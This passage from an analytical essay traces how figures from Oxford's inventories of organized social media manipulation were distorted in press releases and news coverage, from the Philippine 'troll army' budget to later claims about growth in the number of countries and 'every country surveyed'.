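Most readers learned of the inventories through a number in a news story. Some of these numbers had changed meaning by the time they appeared in the news, and the change often began in the Institute's own report or the press release that accompanied it.

### The Philippine "troll army"

In the 2017 tables, Bradshaw and Howard listed the Philippines with a budget of $200,000 and a staff of 400 to 500. They did not give a source for each figure, but their bibliography includes "Duterte's P10M social media campaign: Organic, volunteer-driven", an article the Philippine news site Rappler published in June 2016, a month after Rodrigo Duterte won the presidency. Ten million pesos was then worth a little over $200,000.

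In that article Nic Gabunada, a former advertising executive who ran Duterte's social media campaign, explained how the campaign worked. A blogger who writes as Joe America summarized the article ten days later in *Understanding President Duterte #3* (2016). According to the summary, 400 or 500 volunteers did almost all the work and the campaign used no bots. Each week the volunteers sent out a topic, most of them to their own online groups of 300 to 6,000 members. Guerrero (2016), in *The Du30 phenomenon*, quoted Gabunada from what looks like the same interview, in which he said that the team had used "live people, not bots" and had not spent all of its budget of 10 million pesos ($214,199).

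Both numbers match, so Oxford's figures very probably came from the Rappler article. But they mean something different in the table, where Bradshaw and Howard listed the volunteers under "Staff capacity" and did not note that the budget was a ceiling. They also coded fake accounts in the Philippines as automated rather than human-run, the reverse of what Gabunada had claimed.

They cited The New Republic's *Rodrigo Duterte's Army of Online Trolls*, from earlier in 2017, for the bots and for the statement that Duterte's "keyboard trolls" were hired. The article gives much the same budget, "just over $200,000", but says Gabunada used it to pay hundreds of prominent online voices. It names no source for the claim about the payments. Its main evidence for bots is an estimate by Affinio, a social media analytics firm, that 20% of the Twitter accounts mentioning Duterte were automated. The estimate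 doesn't show who ran those accounts or whether they all supported him.

Gabunada is not a neutral witness either, since a campaign manager has an incentive to describe a campaign as spontaneous. In the BBC's *Trolls and triumph*, which is also in Oxford's bibliography, Gabunada calls the campaign "a whole volunteer movement". But the BBC reports that Rappler had investigated pro-Duterte networks and found what seemed to be fake accounts, bots and trolls.

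VERA Files (2019) reported that in March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in a network allegedly connected to Gabunada. About 3.6 million accounts had followed the network's pages. The removal came almost three years after the election, so it cannot show what the 2016 budget paid for, but it gives some reason to doubt that the campaign was "organic". The campaign probably mixed real volunteers with paid and fake accounts. It is unknown how much of the $200,000, if any, went to trolls.

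News reports mostly omitted that doubt. *Duterte camp spent $200,000 for troll army, Oxford study finds* (Matsuzawa, 2017), on the Philippine site Philstar.com, reported that the whole sum was spent on hiring trolls. Global Voices' *'Troll-in-Chief'* described the 400 to 500 volunteers as the troll army's regular staff. *Oxford University is 'for stupid people', claims Philippines president* (Pells, 2017), in Britain's *Independent*, had a subheading about "millions spent on hiring Twitter trolls". The sum was in the millions only in pesos, since the same article converts ten million pesos to about £153,000.

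Rappler was more careful and described a campaign of both volunteers and paid people. It still attributed the $200,000 figure to Oxford, although the figure had very probably come from Rappler's own interview a year earlier. An attentive reader could have worked this out from a separate Rappler article on the study, which listed the Philippine news stories that Bradshaw and Howard had cited, including two from Rappler.

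### Duterte's reply

Duterte answered a question about the study on 24 July 2017, at a press conference after his State of the Nation address. According to Rappler, he questioned the amount ("I spent P10 million? Me?"), then said he had spent more than that in the election. He said "They were all during the campaign" and that he no longer needed defending. He also called Oxford "a school for the stupid people".

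Rappler and Global Voices both reported Duterte's answer as an admission that he had paid people to defend him online. That is a fair reading given the question, but he is quoted only on how much he spent and when, and does not mention trolls. His answer also conflicts with Gabunada's statement that the team had not spent its ten million, unless Duterte was counting other expenses.

His party, PDP-Laban, denied the allegations. Matsuzawa reported that Ronwald Munsayac, of the party's public information committee, said it had never hired or used trolls and called the allegations "plain and simple ignorant".

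Duterte denied that payments to the trolls continued, but Bradshaw and Howard had not quite claimed that they did. They wrote that many of the trolls hired for the election "continue to spread and amplify messages" for him in office, but did not say whether anyone was still paying them. ABS-CBN's *Duterte* (2017) reported that the study claimed his team had kept them on the payroll.

Duterte's supporters then flooded the University of Oxford's Facebook page with hostile posts. Global Voices suggested that the posts seemed to confirm the findings, but sincere supporters might well have posted the same things. The university told Pells that it would not comment.

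The argument resumed in November 2017, when Freedom House reported that members of a pro-Duterte "keyboard army" could earn 500 to 3,000 pesos a day. Duterte's communications secretary, Martin Andanar, replied that his office employed no such army and that the president simply had millions of supporters, 16 million of whom had voted. The Inquirer's story on the exchange, *No army of paid trolls, just 16M voters, Palace insists* (2017), repeated Oxford's $200,000 figure alongside Freedom House's findings.

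Freedom House probably took this point from Bradshaw and Howard, though a reader could easily mistake the two reports for independent studies that agree. The passage the Inquirer quotes from Freedom House also describes accounts that "continue to spread and amplify messages", in a sentence almost identical to Oxford's. Freedom House added that any link to official channels was unclear. The daily pay rates are not in the 2017 inventory and must come from another source.

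### From "more evidence" to "more manipulation"

The most widely repeated figure in 2019 was the growth in the number of countries using organized manipulation. In that year's edition, Bradshaw and Howard put the increase at "150%" and warned on the same page that better detection explained part of it. The Oxford Internet Institute left the warning out of its press release, *Use of social media to manipulate public opinion now a global problem* (2019), which states that manipulation "has more than doubled since 2017".

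On the same day, 26 September, The New York Times' *At Least 70 Countries Have Had Disinformation Campaigns, Study Finds* reported that governments' use of these techniques "is growing". It also reported that the number of countries with such campaigns had more than doubled in two years, a claim the institute itself was making.

Later accounts were less precise. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Coverage* (2019), a list of press reports on that year's inventory, includes a *New York Times Magazine* piece in which the number of countries "nearly doubled to 70" in about two years. The 2019 total was two and a half times the 2017 figure. ASIS International's *Disinformation Campaigns Affected at Least 70 countries*, written for security professionals, repeated the 150% figure as an increase in the number of countries using manipulation and did not mention detection in that sentence.

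Bradshaw and Howard had found parties or politicians using computational propaganda in 45 of the 70 countries, but the institute's press release wrongly called these "45 democracies". It also listed 26 authoritarian states, which would make 71 countries on a list of 70. The institute repeated the inventory's doubtful figure of 80% for the share of countries with bots, and so did the technology site TechCrunch.

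The Global Disinformation Index, an organization that studies online disinformation, misread the 2019 list of countries. It wrote in *The New Trends of Influence Operations* (2019) that "over 70 countries" had been the target of a disinformation campaign "in the last year". The list has exactly 70 countries, draws on about a decade of evidence, and names countries as organizers of campaigns, not as targets. Many of these campaigns target the organizing country's own citizens, so the mistake matters less for them. But a country can be targeted without being on the list. Bradshaw and Howard described in 2017 how pro-Russian trolls abused the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro, yet Finland is not on the 2019 list.

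### Every country surveyed

In January 2021 the University of Oxford announced that the researchers had found evidence of manipulation in "every one of the 80+ countries surveyed". The science news site Phys.org reprinted the sentence in *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem, report finds* (2021). Anyone who took "surveyed" in its ordinary sense would conclude that the team had picked 81 countries, examined them all and found cyber troops in every one. That result would be alarming and would suggest that almost any other country had cyber troops too.

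The list includes only countries with evidence of organized social media manipulation, so the proportion with evidence would be 100% whether the list had 28 countries or five.

Calculating a rate requires knowing how many countries the team searched. The 81 positive cases would be 81% if it had properly searched 100 countries, but about 42% if it had searched all of the world's roughly 195. Either rate would be a minimum, since some cyber troops go unreported.

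The university's figure of more than 93% of countries using disinformation is likewise a share of the 81 countries in the inventory, not of all countries. The inventory also cannot support the university's warning that the level of manipulation had "soared", because the researchers did not measure how much took place in any country.

### India and Malaysia

National newspapers mostly reported the findings about their own country. *The Indian Express* reported that India was one of seven countries whose state actors used Facebook and Twitter to influence foreign audiences. It added that the researchers had found at least seven instances of cyber troops in India and that private contractors were the most active. A count of instances can show that contractors were the most common kind of organizer found, but not that they were the most active.

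In Malaysia, The Star reported that the country had a medium-capacity team of 50 to 2,000 people, a range too wide to show much about the team's size. The article attributed the activity to government agencies, politicians and parties without saying which ones were in power at the time. The opposition won the election of May 2018, and the 2018 inventory dates the first report of such activity in Malaysia to 2008, so some of the evidence may concern the government that voters had since removed. Because the listing combines ten years of evidence, it is easy to use against whichever government is in office when it is published.

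### After the fourth edition

The 2020 inventory was the last of the four. Fifteen months after it was published, Bradshaw and colleagues still called it "this year's inventory" on a project web page dated 20 April 2022, which suggests that nothing had replaced it by then. This may be partly because the European Research Council's grant to the project had ended in 2020.

Much of the later evidence comes from companies that find campaigns on their own services. Social media platforms disclosed takedowns while the series was still running, as Facebook did with the network linked to Gabunada. The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, have since begun publishing reports on accounts they banned for misuse, including some that used their models to write material for covert political campaigns.

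An AI company can see an operator drafting comments or inventing personas before anything goes online, which the Oxford team rarely could. It cannot see operators who use a competitor's model or run a downloadable one on their own computers. Much of what these companies describe is ordinary text, such as articles and comments, produced quickly and in several languages.

In the 2020 edition, Bradshaw and colleagues reported few political deepfakes, which are realistic video, images or sound fabricated with software to show a person doing or saying something they never did. The finding covers what journalists and researchers had documented by late 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, so it doesn't show how common deepfakes are in 2026. A count of deepfakes would also leave out the text that the AI companies report, most of which doesn't imitate any real person.

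Adding the countries named in these newer reports to Oxford's 81 would produce a total that means very little. The inventory requires a formal tie to a government or party, but a company may ban a network without knowing whether a government, a party or a private client ordered the work. A company may also name the country where the operators are based, which may not be the country of whoever hired them. And, as with Oxford's own additions, a country's first appearance would not show that its cyber troops were new.
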